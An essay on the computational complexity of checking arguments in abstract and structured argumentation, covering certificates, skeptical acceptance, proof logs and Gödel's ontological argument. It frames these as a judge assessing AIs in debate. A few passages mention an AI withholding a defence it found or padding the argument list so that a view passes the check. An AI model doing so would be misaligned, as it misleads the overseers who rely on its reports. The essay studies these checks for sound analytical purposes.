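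Some of these explanations are easy to check. Saribatur and colleagues prove that any strongly admissible set that attacks an argument fully explains why that argument is rejected. In such a set, every chain of defence ends in arguments that nothing attacks, as with {*a*, *c*} in the chain. In the experience-machine graph, {*r*} explains the rejection of *b* this way. To check such a set, a judge starts with its unattacked members, adds the members they defend, and repeats this step until the whole set is covered. But strongly admissible sets always lie inside the grounded extension, so they explain only those rejections that the judge could have found by computing that extension.

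Some arguments are indefensible even though nothing in the grounded extension attacks them. One is *w*, the argument added earlier that both *u* and *v* attack. Only *v* attacks *u*, so defending *w* against *u* would require accepting *v*, which also attacks *w*. The set {*u*} is therefore a complete explanation of why *w* is rejected, and in this case the explanation is easy to follow.

But in general, a short explanation can be hard to check. If it names three of the 40 arguments, there are about 137 billion ways to put back some of the other 37, and the explanation is correct only if none of these combinations makes the rejected argument defensible. Saribatur and colleagues prove that checking an explanation is coNP-complete, the same complexity as checking the original claim of rejection. Finding a small explanation is even harder. Niskanen and Järvisalo show that deciding whether there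 is one of at most a given size is Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

Experiments give a somewhat more hopeful picture. Saribatur and colleagues tested their program on 211 rejected arguments, in graphs of up to 10,000 arguments from a 2019 solver competition. It found a provably smallest explanation in fewer than half of the cases. None of these explanations had more than six elements, but the solved cases may have been the ones with the shortest explanations. Niskanen and Järvisalo used a faster method on the same kind of benchmark and solved over 80% of the cases. Some of the smallest explanations it found had more than 4,000 elements, but all those with more than 50 came from a single family of artificially constructed graphs. We don't know whether philosophical debates resemble these benchmarks.

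Niskanen and Järvisalo also study diagnoses, which are sets of arguments whose removal would make the rejected argument defensible. For *b* the diagnosis is {*r*}. An AI can prove that a diagnosis works by presenting a position that is admissible once those arguments are removed, and deciding whether a diagnosis of at most a given size exists is only NP-complete. A diagnosis could help somebody who still believes the status quo explanation, since it identifies the experiment they would have to dispute. But it doesn't prove that *b* was indefensible before *r* was removed, because *b* might already have had a defence that the AI withheld.

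### What a defence is worth

In the experience-machine graph, both *h* and *m* have certificates, so one AI could argue for hedonism and another against it, and both would pass the check honestly. Passing shows only that a view is defensible given the listed arguments and attacks, not that it is true or even more plausible than its rival.

One objection is that the test is too weak to be useful. Five of the six arguments pass it, and an AI that controls the list can make the sixth pass too. It only has to add the argument that people's answers about imaginary machines are no evidence of what they would do, and list it as an attack on *r*. If nobody lists a reply, the new argument and *b* form an admissible set. The 1,600 look-ups don't test whether a reply is good, so somebody has to judge whether the new argument really defeats *r*.

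The test does exclude *b* from the graph as it stands, and this matters to the debate about hedonism. The appeal to status quo bias is attractive because it lets a hedonist explain away one awkward intuition and keep all the others. Without *b*, the hedonist has to rely on *u* and give up all intuitions about far-fetched cases, including any that favour hedonism. A certificate thus shows a judge what somebody can hold alongside a view to defend it. A judge who finds *u* incredible learns that they can't use this defence of hedonism. Every defence of hedonism in this small graph needs *u*, but in general a claim like that is also a claim that no position of a certain kind exists.

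I think the reply succeeds, but it relies on the expensive half of the problem.

Excluding *b* means showing that nobody can defend it. Thimm, Cerutti and Vallati (2020), in *On Computing the Set of Acceptable Arguments in Abstract Argumentation*, argue that knowing which arguments belong to no extension saves human analysts effort, because they can decide whether those arguments deserve a closer look. They also prove that checking a complete list of the defensible arguments is DP-complete. In the experience-machine graph, the positions {*r*, *u*, *h*} and {*r*, *v*, *m*} show that all five arguments on the list can be defended, but neither shows that *b* should be left off. Thimm and colleagues gave programs 20 minutes per graph to compute such lists for 1,568 benchmark graphs, and the best method failed on 697.

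A judge can avoid this problem by putting the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim, and treating a view as undefended until somebody presents a position that passes the check. The judge will then never accept an indefensible view in the graph, but may fail to accept some defensible ones, because nobody has found their defence or because the only AI that found it had a reason not to share it.

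## Showing that every defensible position agrees

Hedonism and the case against it can both be defensible, so a judge can't use defensibility to decide which to believe. An AI might therefore make the stronger claim that people on either side of the dispute have to accept its argument. Formally, an argument that belongs to every reasonable view is skeptically accepted, which means that every extension contains it.

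Take the experience-machine graph with the two extra arguments *w* and *x*, where *u* and *v* both attack *w*, and *w* attacks *x*. Let *w* be the argument that ethicists may cite intuitions about far-fetched cases when they like the result and ignore them otherwise, and let *x* be the argument that an ethical theory needs one rule for all such intuitions. The preferred extensions are {*r*, *u*, *h*, *x*} and {*r*, *v*, *m*, *x*}, so people who think these intuitions are no evidence (*u*) and people who think ethics can't do without them (*v*) both accept *x*.

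"Every extension" covers only the positions that the listed arguments allow. Suppose somebody adds *k*, the argument that some of these intuitions are evidence and others are not. It attacks *u* and *v*, and they attack it back. If nobody lists an attack from *k* on *w*, then {*k*, *w*} is admissible, because *k* attacks both objections to *w*. This position rejects *x*, so adding one argument has ended the agreement on *x*.

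People can also agree on a conclusion without agreeing on any argument for it. *What Is A Skeptical Proof?* gives the example of Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker, which suggests he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests he wasn't. In one argument, he was interested in politics because he was a pacifist, and in another, because he wasn't. Each of the two preferred extensions contains one of these arguments. Both extensions therefore support the conclusion that Nixon was interested in politics, but neither argument is skeptically accepted, because neither is in both extensions.

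### How hard it is to decide

Dvořák and Dunne give the following results, where the last column is the cost of checking a single extension that somebody proposes.

| Semantics | Deciding whether every extension contains a given argument | Checking a proposed extension |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible | Trivial: the answer is always no | Efficient |
| Grounded | P-complete | P-complete |
| Complete | P-complete | Efficient |
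| Stable | coNP-complete | Efficient |
| Ideal | Θ₂ᴾ-complete | Θ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Preferred | Π₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Semi-stable, stage | Π₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

The first row is trivial because the empty set is admissible, so no argument belongs to every admissible set. Complete semantics is easy because the grounded extension is the smallest complete extension, so an argument belongs to every complete extension exactly when it belongs to the grounded one.

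The hardness proof for stable semantics reuses the debate about the formula φ. Dvořák and Dunne add one argument, not-φ, whose only attacker is φ. A stable extension attacks everything outside it, so it contains not-φ exactly when it doesn't contain φ. Not-φ therefore belongs to every stable extension exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. The four-variable formula from before has 16 assignments and gives 16 stable extensions. Ten contain φ, so not-φ belongs to the other six. An unsatisfiable formula with 40 variables would give about a trillion stable extensions, and somebody would have to establish that not-φ belongs to all of them.

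A consensus under stable semantics can be trivial, because if a graph has no stable extension, every argument counts as belonging to all of them. This happens often in practice. *ICCMA 2023*, by Järvisalo, Lehtonen and Niskanen, reports on that year's International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation, in which programs answered questions about 329 graphs and one randomly chosen argument in each. The programs found that the argument belonged to every stable extension in 140 graphs but to at least one in only 120, because 101 of the graphs had no stable extension. A judge who is told that every stable extension accepts an argument should therefore ask to see a stable extension. If the claim also requires that a stable extension exist, deciding it becomes DP-complete.

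### How a self-attacking argument adds a quantifier

Under preferred semantics, the question has the for-all-exists form. Dvořák and Dunne adapt the proof from one by Dunne and Trevor Bench-Capon, and a tiny formula is enough to follow it. Let φ be the formula that is true exactly when *y* and *z* have different truth values. It is the conjunction of two clauses, "*y* or *z*" and "not-*y* or not-*z*".

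The usual translation gives a debate with seven arguments: *y*, not-*y*, *z*, not-*z*, one for the failure of each clause, and φ. It has four preferred extensions, one for each assignment, and φ belongs to the two in which *y* and *z* differ. Checking whether every preferred extension contains φ therefore means checking whether every assignment satisfies the formula, which is a coNP problem. In this example, the answer is no.

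We now add an argument *s* that attacks itself, *z* and not-*z*, and let φ attack *s*. No admissible set contains *s*, because it attacks itself. But anyone who accepts *z* or not-*z* still has to answer *s*, and must accept φ to do so, because φ is the only other argument that attacks *s*. Accepting φ requires *y* and *z* to have different values, so the positions in which they are equal are no longer defensible. Two preferred extensions remain, {*y*, not-*z*, φ} and {not-*y*, *z*, φ}, and both contain φ.

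The set {*y*} is still admissible and lacks φ, but it isn't a preferred extension, because we can add not-*z* and φ to it. A preferred extension without φ exists only if, for some value of *y*, no value of *z* passes the test. So the claim that every preferred extension contains φ now means that for every *y* there is a *z* that differs from it, which is true.

Adding a third clause, not-*z*, makes the claim false. If *y* is true, setting *z* to false still satisfies every clause. If *y* is false, the first clause holds only if *z* is true, and the third only if *z* is false, so they can't both hold. No argument can then be added to the position {not-*y*}, so {not-*y*} is a preferred extension that doesn't contain φ.

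The same construction works for any number of *y* and *z* variables. The difficulty comes from the positions that the self-attacking argument leaves unfinished, such as {not-*y*}, which neither accepts φ nor attacks it. *Complexity-Sensitive Decision Procedures for Abstract Argumentation* (Dvořák, Järvisalo and colleagues, 2014) shows that the problem drops to coNP when every preferred extension is stable, since a stable extension leaves no argument undecided. The problem is still Π₂ᴾ-complete if we know only that the graph has at least one stable extension.

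### Refuting a claim of consensus

Under stable semantics, refuting a consensus is much easier than confirming one. An AI that denies the consensus can present a stable extension that lacks the argument, which the judge can check quickly, while an AI that asserts the consensus has to rule out every such extension. The roles were reversed in the earlier dispute about whether anyone can defend hedonism, where the AI that said yes had the certificate.

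Under preferred semantics, a counterexample can also be hard to check, because a position that lacks an argument may either attack it or leave it undecided. The set {*r*} is admissible and lacks *x*, but it doesn't refute the consensus on *x*, because every preferred extension that contains {*r*} also contains *x*. To use a position that leaves the argument undecided as a counterexample, an AI must show that the position is a preferred extension, and checking that is coNP-complete.

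A judge can easily check a refutation of the claim that every position accepts an argument *a*. Suppose an admissible set *S* attacks *a*. Every admissible set is part of some preferred extension, so some preferred extension *E* contains *S*. Then *E* also attacks *a*, and since *E* is conflict-free, it can't contain *a*. The judge only has to check that *S* is admissible and attacks *a*, without seeing *E*. In the experience-machine graph, the one-member set {*u*} refutes the claim that every position accepts *m*. Refuting the same claim about *h* takes {*r*, *v*, *m*}, because *m* has to be defended against its own attackers.

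This shortcut doesn't work for the formula with three clauses. The only attackers of φ are the arguments that a clause fails, and no admissible set contains any of them, so no defensible position rejects φ. The counterexample {not-*y*} can't be extended to include φ. To confirm that, the judge has to show that no value of *z* works, which is trivial for one variable and may be very hard for 40.

Programs use the shortcut when they can. *A Reduct-based Approach to Skeptical Preferred Reasoning in Abstract Argumentation* (Bengel, Sander and Thimm, 2025) describes an algorithm that searches through complete extensions that don't contain the argument. If it finds one that attacks the argument, it stops and reports a counterexample. Otherwise it tries to enlarge the extension. If it can't, the extension is preferred and is itself a counterexample. If the extension can be enlarged, the algorithm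 sets aside the extensions it has shown not to be maximal and looks for another, answering yes only when none are left.

Järvisalo and colleagues report that solvers in the competition settled 303 of the 329 questions about preferred semantics, and that the answer was no in 271 of them. A counterexample can support each of those 271 answers. We can't infer from this how rare consensus is in philosophy, because the graphs came mostly from random generators and from problems such as planning.

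An AI might also claim to have listed every argument that all defensible positions accept. To check the list, the judge has to confirm that every position accepts each listed argument and that, for each omitted argument, at least one position does not accept it. Bengel, Thimm and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithms for Computing the Set of Acceptable Arguments* that this check is DP-complete under stable semantics. Under preferred semantics it is complete for DP₂, which combines a Σ₂ᴾ condition with a Π₂ᴾ condition just as DP combines NP with coNP.

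### Cautious substitutes

When these questions take too much computation, a judge can ask the narrower question of whether an argument is in the grounded extension. Every complete, preferred or stable extension contains the grounded extension, so any argument in it belongs to the consensus. The judge can compute the grounded extension in polynomial time. Alternatively, an AI can supply a derivation that lists the accepted arguments in order and names, for each attacker, an earlier argument that answers it. A program can check such a derivation in one pass.

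The derivation can use any strongly admissible set that contains the argument, and doesn't have to cover the whole grounded extension. *Strong Admissibility, a Tractable Algorithmic Approach (proofs)* (2022) notes that the grounded extension is the largest strongly admissible set, so it is the worst choice for a short explanation. Finding the smallest strongly admissible set that contains the argument is much harder than verifying a given one, but this matters mainly when a person has to read the explanation.

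In the original experience-machine graph, grounded reasoning accepts only *r*, which is also the only argument that all the preferred extensions share, so a judge loses nothing by being cautious. With *w* and *x* added, grounded reasoning still accepts only *r*, so a cautious judge misses *x*, even though every preferred extension contains it.

If one side of the dispute between *u* and *v* must be right, refusing to accept *x* is overcautious. If both could be wrong, as someone who holds *k* believes, their agreement is weak evidence for *x*, and I think the cautious judge does better.

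The competition's benchmarks give some idea of how many arguments a cautious method misses. One entrant, harper++, answers such questions from the grounded extension alone. According to Järvisalo and colleagues, it accepted 29 of the 32 arguments known to belong to every preferred extension and didn't wrongly accept any.

A more serious weakness is that one bad argument can empty the grounded extension. Suppose someone argues *g*, that no argument should convince anybody, and someone else replies with *t*, that *g* undermines itself. Then *g* attacks every argument, including itself, and *t* attacks *g*. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty and the judge can no longer accept even *r*. Yet nobody can defend *g*, and every preferred extension still contains both *r* and *t*.

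The ideal extension avoids this problem. It is the largest admissible set that lies inside every preferred extension. Here it is {*r*, *t*}. Dunne proves in *The Computational Complexity of Ideal Semantics I* that an admissible set lies inside every preferred extension exactly when none of its attackers belongs to an admissible set. The set {*r*, *t*} meets this condition because its only attacker, *g*, attacks itself and so cannot belong to an admissible set.

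To find the ideal extension, a program first checks, for every argument in the graph, whether some defensible position contains it. It keeps the defensible arguments that have no defensible attacker. Then it repeatedly removes any argument that the remaining ones fail to defend, until nothing changes. Only the first step requires answering NP questions, and since none depends on the answer to another, they can all be answered in one batch. Θ₂ᴾ is the class of problems that an efficient program can solve with one such batch. It contains NP and coNP and lies within Π₂ᴾ. If the standard conjectures hold, finding the whole ideal extension is therefore easier than deciding whether a single argument belongs to every preferred extension.

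Ideal reasoning still doesn't accept *x*, although *x* passes the first step because its only attacker, *w*, is indefensible. Defending *x* against *w* requires *u* or *v*, which the program has already discarded because they attack each other. The judge also can't easily check whether the ideal extension leaves out arguments like *x*. Dunne proves that deciding whether it contains all the skeptically accepted arguments is Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

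Dunne's test suggests a useful certificate. An AI that claims a consensus can present an admissible set containing the argument, together with a proof that no defensible position attacks that set. The judge can quickly check that the set is admissible. The claim that no defensible position attacks it is a coNP claim, and programs have a standard way to prove such claims.

### Proofs that a program can check

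To test whether every stable extension contains *x*, a program translates the graph into a logical formula, as before, and adds the condition that *x* is out. If nothing satisfies the resulting formula, every stable extension contains *x*. For this graph the proof is short. If *x* is out, then *w* must be in, so *u* and *v* must both be out. But *u* is in whenever *v* is out, which is a contradiction.

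Larger formulas usually require guesses. A solver tries some values, reaches a contradiction, and learns a new clause that rules out similar failures. It can write each new clause to a log. For each clause in the log, a separate checker assumes that the clause is false and follows the forced consequences until it reaches a contradiction. This shows that the clause follows from the earlier ones. If the log ends in an outright contradiction, no assignment of values satisfies the formula.

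Checking a proof requires no guessing. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024), which uses such proofs for a problem about placing sensors, notes that checkers are much simpler than solvers and that solvers have commonly produced proofs since 2013. According to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025), the main competition for SAT solvers now counts a formula as unsolved if the checker runs out of time on the proof.

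A judge who relies on these proofs has to trust the checker and the translation from graph to formula. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), about AI agents that build formally verified checkers, includes bogus proofs for formulas that are easy to satisfy. One formula is "(*x₁* or *x₂*) and (not-*x₁* or *x₂*)", which is true whenever *x₂* is. Its supposed proof is a single line that asserts a contradiction without giving reasons, so a checker that didn't require reasons would accept it.

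Correct proofs may be exponentially long, and for simple formats this is true even if the conjecture that NP and coNP differ is wrong. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the form of reasoning behind the logs described above, needs exponentially long proofs to show that *n* + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only *n* holes, which a person can see by counting. Richer formats have short proofs of this, but no format is known to have short proofs of everything.

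Proof size was also a practical problem for the organisers of the 2023 competition. To check that a reported extension was preferred, they used a SAT solver to search for a larger complete extension, recorded the solver's proof that none existed, and ran a separate checker on the proof. They verified nearly all the reported extensions, but in 16 cases the proof was too large for the available memory.

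Confirming a consensus under preferred semantics generally takes more than one proof of this kind. The search algorithm of Bengel and colleagues suggests that a full certificate could consist of a list of defensible positions that contain the argument and a proof that every complete extension without the argument lies inside one of them. No preferred extension could then lack the argument, because a preferred extension can't be part of a larger defensible position. For *x*, the list is {*r*, *u*, *h*, *x*} and {*r*, *v*, *m*, *x*}. The only complete extension without *x* is {*r*}, which lies inside both.

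In other debates the list can be enormous. The construction with *y* and *z* variables needs a separate entry for each assignment to the *y* variables, because different assignments contradict each other and can't share a position. Fifty such variables require about a million billion entries. Similarly, Dvořák and colleagues note that their solving procedures may need exponentially many calls to a SAT solver, and that this is unavoidable unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

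ICCMA requires much less. Under the *Rules* for the main track of its latest edition, in 2025, a solver that denies that an argument is skeptically accepted has to print an extension that doesn't contain the argument. For preferred semantics, it can instead print an admissible set that attacks the argument. A solver that affirms skeptical acceptance only has to print "YES".

Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner report in *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* that they checked the counterexamples with a SAT solver, and with recorded proofs where necessary. For ideal extensions, they checked only that the solvers agreed. In a separate track on changing graphs, the two entrants disagreed on one instance of skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics. A counterexample from the solver that answered no could have settled it. When all the solvers answer yes, their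 agreement is some evidence that the answer is correct, but they could share a mistake because many of them use similar translations and SAT solvers.

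## Arguments with premises and inferences inside them

An argument graph records which arguments attack which, but not whether any argument's premises support its conclusion. If an AI supplies the graph, the judge has to check that support too, because the graph shows both a non sequitur and a valid argument as a single point. Formal systems of structured argumentation address this by building arguments from premises and inference rules, and deriving the attacks from what the arguments contain.

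### A certificate for a single argument

In logic-based argumentation, an argument is a claim together with a set of premises that is consistent, entails the claim, and is minimal, meaning that the claim no longer follows if we drop any premise. Without the consistency condition, a contradictory set of premises would count as an argument for every claim. Minimality excludes unnecessary premises, which are easy to overlook. When the philosophers Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta gave a theorem prover their reconstruction of Anselm's ontological argument for the existence of God, they discovered that one of its three premises was enough to derive the conclusion.

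The argument *m* from the experience-machine debate meets all three conditions if we spell it out like this:

1. People would refuse the machine.
2. If people would refuse the machine, they value something besides pleasure.
3. If people value something besides pleasure, pleasure is not the only good.

The claim is that pleasure is not the only good. An AI can certify the argument with a short proof and four assignments of truth values. One assignment makes all the premises true, so they are consistent. Each of the other three makes two premises true and the claim false, so those two premises don't entail the claim on their own.

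| What the assignment shows | People would refuse | People value something besides pleasure | Pleasure is not the only good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The premises are consistent | True | True | True |
| Premise 1 is needed | False | False | False |
| Premise 2 is needed | True | False | False |
| Premise 3 is needed | True | True | False |

The proof has two steps. Premises 1 and 2 imply that people value something besides pleasure, and that result together with premise 3 implies the claim.

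The assignments for minimality also describe ways to resist the argument. The row for premise 2 describes the position of someone who appeals to status quo bias. The row for premise 3 describes the position of a hedonist who thinks that people value some things that aren't good in themselves.

An argument with 40 premises needs 41 truth assignments, one to show that the premises are consistent and one per premise to show that the claim doesn't follow without it. A program can check each assignment in one pass. Only the proof that the premises entail the claim can be very long. Deciding entailment in propositional logic is coNP-complete, so unless NP = coNP, some valid arguments have no short proof. Checking an argument combines this coNP condition with the NP conditions of consistency and minimality, and is DP-complete, as Creignou, Egly and Schmidt (2018) explain in *Complexity Classifications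 for logic-based Argumentation*.

Finding an argument is harder. Suppose an AI has a knowledge base, a stock of statements it may use as premises. Deciding whether the knowledge base contains an argument for a given claim is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. This means deciding whether some consistent selection of statements exists such that every assignment that makes them all true also makes the claim true. A judge who doubts a particular statement might want to know whether any argument for the claim uses it, and deciding that is equally hard.

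The difference between finding an argument and checking one is clearer when every premise is a Horn clause, meaning a plain fact, a rule with one conclusion, or a statement that certain things can't all be true. The premises of *m* are all facts or rules. A program can work out what follows from Horn premises by starting with the facts and applying the rules until nothing new appears. This makes checking an argument efficient, but Creignou and colleagues show that finding one is still NP-hard. One of their proofs uses a knowledge base with groups of three mutually incompatible statements. Any argument for the claim must include exactly one statement from each group, and the chosen statements must be consistent with each other. With 20 groups, there are about 3.5 billion ways to pick one statement from each.

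The difficulty disappears if the knowledge base contains only facts and rules. All its statements can then be true together, so an AI can start with the whole knowledge base and delete whatever the claim doesn't need.

An argument can be consistent, minimal and valid but still useless, as in "Pleasure is not the only good, therefore pleasure is not the only good."

### Assumptions and their contraries

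Philosophers often argue from assumptions they would give up if given a good enough objection. In assumption-based argumentation, a position is a set of such assumptions. A framework consists of inference rules, a set of statements that serve as assumptions, and a contrary for each assumption. A set of assumptions attacks an assumption if the contrary of that assumption can be derived from the set using the rules.

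Suppose hedonism is an assumption, and its contrary is that pleasure is not the only good. Someone who assumes that people's choices reveal what they value, and that what people value is good, can derive this contrary from the fact that people would refuse the experience machine. These two assumptions together attack hedonism. Somebody had to stipulate the attack in the argument graph, but here it follows from the rules and contraries.

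A framework is flat if none of its assumptions can be derived from the others. If an AI proposes a position in a flat framework with 40 assumptions, a judge can check whether the position is admissible by asking at most 80 questions about what follows from what. The judge first asks, for each assumption, whether its contrary follows from the position. If the contrary of one of the position's own assumptions follows, the position attacks itself. Otherwise, the judge pools all the assumptions that the position doesn't attack and asks whether the contrary of any of the position's assumptions follows from the pool. If so, the position has left an objection unanswered; otherwise, it is admissible.

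How hard the check is therefore depends on how hard those questions are. Dvořák and Dunne express all their upper bounds in terms of this cost, and compare three older systems that fit the framework:

- Logic programs have rules that may rely on the absence of a proof, such as "conclude A if B holds and nothing proves C". What follows from a set of assumptions is easy to compute.
- Default logic adds rules of thumb to classical logic. For example, if someone made a promise, and nothing suggests that anybody forced them to, conclude that they should keep it. Deciding what follows is coNP-complete.
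- Autoepistemic logic lets a reasoner draw conclusions from what they themselves believe or don't believe. Deciding what follows is again coNP-complete, and the framework isn't flat.

The last three columns of the table give the class for which each problem is complete.

| System | Flat | Does some stable extension support the claim? | Does some admissible set support it? | Do all preferred extensions support it? |
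|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic programs | Yes | NP | NP | Π₂ᴾ |
| Default logic | Yes | Σ₂ᴾ | Σ₂ᴾ | Π₃ᴾ |
| Autoepistemic logic | No | Σ₂ᴾ | Σ₃ᴾ | Π₄ᴾ |

Logic programs are at the same levels as argument graphs, and default logic is one level higher. Autoepistemic logic reaches the fourth level, where a question has four alternating layers of "for all" and "exists". To confirm that all preferred extensions support a claim in autoepistemic logic, the judge has to consider every position, look for a larger position that disqualifies it, test that larger position against every set of objections, and use truth assignments to settle what follows from each set. Default logic doesn't need the search through sets of objections, because it is flat, and logic programs don't need the truth assignments either.

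Dvořák and Dunne illustrate the extra level in default logic with the formula "(*y₁* or *z₁* or not-*z₂*) and (not-*y₂* or *z₂*)", which is much like φ. People may assume that *y₁* and *y₂* are true or false, but may assume nothing about *z₁* and *z₂*. The position {*y₁*, not-*y₂*} supports the formula, because *y₁* makes the first clause true and not-*y₂* makes the second true, whatever *z₁* and *z₂* are. A judge in the debate about φ could confirm a position like this by looking up attacks, but here the judge also has to confirm that the formula holds for all values of the *z* variables, which in general is a coNP problem.

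The ideal extension is still an alternative to a full consensus that takes less computation. *The Computational Complexity of Ideal Semantics* (Dunne, 2008) shows that an efficient program can compute it for default logic using the answers to a single batch of Σ₂ᴾ questions.

### When one assumption implies another

Flat frameworks can't represent assumptions that depend on one another, though *On Strong and Weak Admissibility in Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) notes that assumptions in ethical deliberation often do. Ulbricht, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Non-flat ABA is an Instance of Bipolar Argumentation*, give an example from a debate about climate change. Someone assumes that the climate is changing and derives that there will be more rain. The claim about rain is also an assumption, so an opponent can attack it.

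A set of assumptions is closed if it contains every assumption that follows from it. In a non-flat framework, an admissible set has to be closed, so nobody can hold a view while rejecting the assumptions it implies. The same rule applies to objectors, so a position has to answer only closed sets of objections. Suppose an objector assumes that intuitions are never evidence, which implies the assumption that the intuition against torture is not evidence. A critic of hedonism can reply by attacking the assumption about torture, because the objector can't hold the general assumption without it.

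This way of replying is common in philosophy, but it makes positions much harder to check. The pool of assumptions that a position doesn't attack may imply one that it does attack. Nobody can then hold the whole pool, but some part of it may be closed and contain an objection that the position doesn't answer, so the judge may have to search through all the parts. Checking whether a set is admissible is coNP-complete even when deciding what follows from a set of assumptions is easy. An AI can no longer prove that a view is defensible just by presenting a position that defends it, though a second AI can still refute the position by presenting an unanswered objection.

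Even the empty set of assumptions may be inadmissible. If an assumption follows from the rules alone, someone who holds no assumptions has left out one they are committed to.

Stable extensions remain easy to check when it is easy to decide what follows from a set of assumptions, because a stable extension attacks every assumption outside it and the judge can test those attacks one by one. The grounded extension is cautious and easy to compute in an argument graph, but it loses that computational advantage here. Lehtonen, Rapberger and colleagues (2024), in *Instantiations and Computational Aspects of Non-Flat Assumption-based Argumentation*, classify deciding whether it supports a claim as DP₂-complete.

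Lehtonen, Rapberger and colleagues prove that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no translation of frameworks into graphs in which positions are easy to check can keep the graphs to a polynomial size in general. An AI that did the translation in advance would face this limit however long it spent. In their experiments, translating into a graph of attacks and supports was still faster on many benchmark frameworks than working on the framework directly.

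### Inferences that can fail

ASPIC+, a widely used system, distinguishes certain premises from those open to doubt. It also distinguishes strict rules, which guarantee their conclusions, from defeasible rules, which only support them. An objection can undermine a doubtful premise, rebut a conclusion reached by a defeasible rule, or undercut the rule by giving a reason why it doesn't apply. The appeal to status quo bias is naturally an undercutting attack, since someone making it can accept that choices usually reveal values and deny only that this one does. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) applies ASPIC+ to moral choices.

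One way to evaluate such a debate is to build all the arguments, draw their graph and apply the methods for argument graphs. But the graph can be enormous. If a chain of reasoning has 20 steps, and two alternative rules support each step, these 40 rules produce over a million arguments for the final conclusion.

Lehtonen, Odekerken and colleagues, in *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Preferential Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+*, avoid this by working directly on the premises and rules. In their main experiments, a program that started by building the arguments solved no test with more than 50 statements. Their own program solved every test with up to 1,200 statements within the limit of ten minutes per test.

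They also show that the difficulty depends on how people rank arguments. When two arguments contradict each other, an attack may fail because the attacker is weaker than its target. Under the last-link principle, the comparison depends on the last defeasible rules in each argument, or on the doubtful premises if there are no such rules. All the main acceptance problems then have the same complexity as in plain argument graphs, because a program can check whether an attack succeeds without examining the whole argument under attack. The weakest-link principle compares all the defeasible rules and doubtful premises that the arguments use. Under this principle, even deciding what the grounded extension supports is NP-hard, though the principle may seem fairer because a chain of reasoning can fail at any step.

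Once people have specified the premises, rules and preferences, programs can apply the definitions reliably. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of ASPIC+ reasoning problems, uses one program to compute the correct answers. A second, independent program reproduced them in all 11,400 evaluations.

### Gödel's ontological argument

Many philosophical arguments need richer logics, with quantifiers and with operators for possibility and necessity. No program can always decide what follows in such a logic, but a program can still check a proof somebody supplies. Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God has become a standard test case. Its basic notion is a positive property, roughly one that a perfect being should have. A being is Godlike if it has every positive property, and Gödel's axioms are meant to show that a Godlike being necessarily exists.

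Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo used theorem provers to check the logician Dana Scott's version of Gödel's ontological argument and found it valid, as they report in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013). Gödel's original axioms, however, are inconsistent. Nobody noticed this from the early 1970s until 2013, when the prover Leo-II detected it automatically, according to the pair's paper *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*.

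The flaw is in Gödel's definition of essence, which counts a property as an essence of a thing if having it necessarily implies having all of the thing's other properties. An impossible property, such as being different from oneself, implies every property, so it counts as an essence of every thing. A thing has necessary existence if each of its essences necessarily has an instance. Gödel assumes that necessary existence is a positive property, and the other axioms imply that every positive property could have an instance. So there could be a thing with necessary existence, but then something would have to be different from itself.

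Scott's definition adds that a thing must have its own essence, which blocks this derivation. *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists, says the Computer* (2020) notes that Scott repaired the argument without knowing it was inconsistent.

A proof checker alone would not have exposed the inconsistency in Gödel's original axioms. It would accept a proof of God's existence from them, because inconsistent axioms entail everything. A certificate must therefore also include a model, here a description of possible worlds in which all the axioms are true. Scott's axioms have a very small model, but Gödel's have none.

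Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo found Leo-II's refutation time-consuming to understand and verify, though the contradiction is easy to follow once explained. People may need a long time to learn from a proof that a program can check in moments.

Computers have also found simpler versions of the argument. One assumes that, in each possible world, the positive properties form an ultrafilter. This means roughly that for every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both. It also means that whatever a positive property implies is positive, and that any two positive properties combine into a positive one. This version further assumes that even infinitely many positive properties combine into a positive one. Being Godlike is then positive. Since a property without instances can't be positive, every world contains a Godlike being.

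Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, notes that the assumption about combining any number of properties is indispensable, because an infinite model satisfies the other axioms but contains no Godlike being. The assignments showed in the same way that each premise of *m* was needed, but this model can't be written out as a finite table, so a judge needs a proof that it has these features.

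A simpler argument is easier to assess. The axioms require every positive property to have an instance, and they make being Godlike a positive property. Someone who doubts that God exists can see this and has little reason to grant both claims. In *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, Benzmüller leaves further investigation of the new variants to theologians and philosophers.

### Whether the formal argument is the intended one

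A proof checker settles whether a conclusion follows from formal axioms, but not whether the axioms are true or whether they express what the philosopher meant.

For example, Scott's axioms imply that whatever is true is necessarily true, a result known as modal collapse. Many philosophers consider this a reason to reject the axioms. But whether Gödel's argument leads to modal collapse depends on what "property" means. "The tallest person in the room" can mean a concept, which picks out different people in different circumstances, or the set of people it picks out in one circumstance. Scott's version applies positivity to concepts, but modal collapse doesn't follow in Melvin Fitting's version, which applies positivity to sets.

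A 2026 dispute shows how much can depend on such choices. Odifreddi and Gomes claimed that modal collapse, where everything true is necessarily true, is an intrinsic feature of any argument that treats positive properties as an ultrafilter and identifies God as its generator, meaning that a property is positive exactly when God has it. Benzmüller refutes this using a model with two possible worlds and one individual, who exists in both. In each world, the positive properties are exactly those the individual has there, so the individual is Godlike and the positive properties form an ultrafilter. But a statement can be true in one world and false in the other, so the model has no modal collapse.

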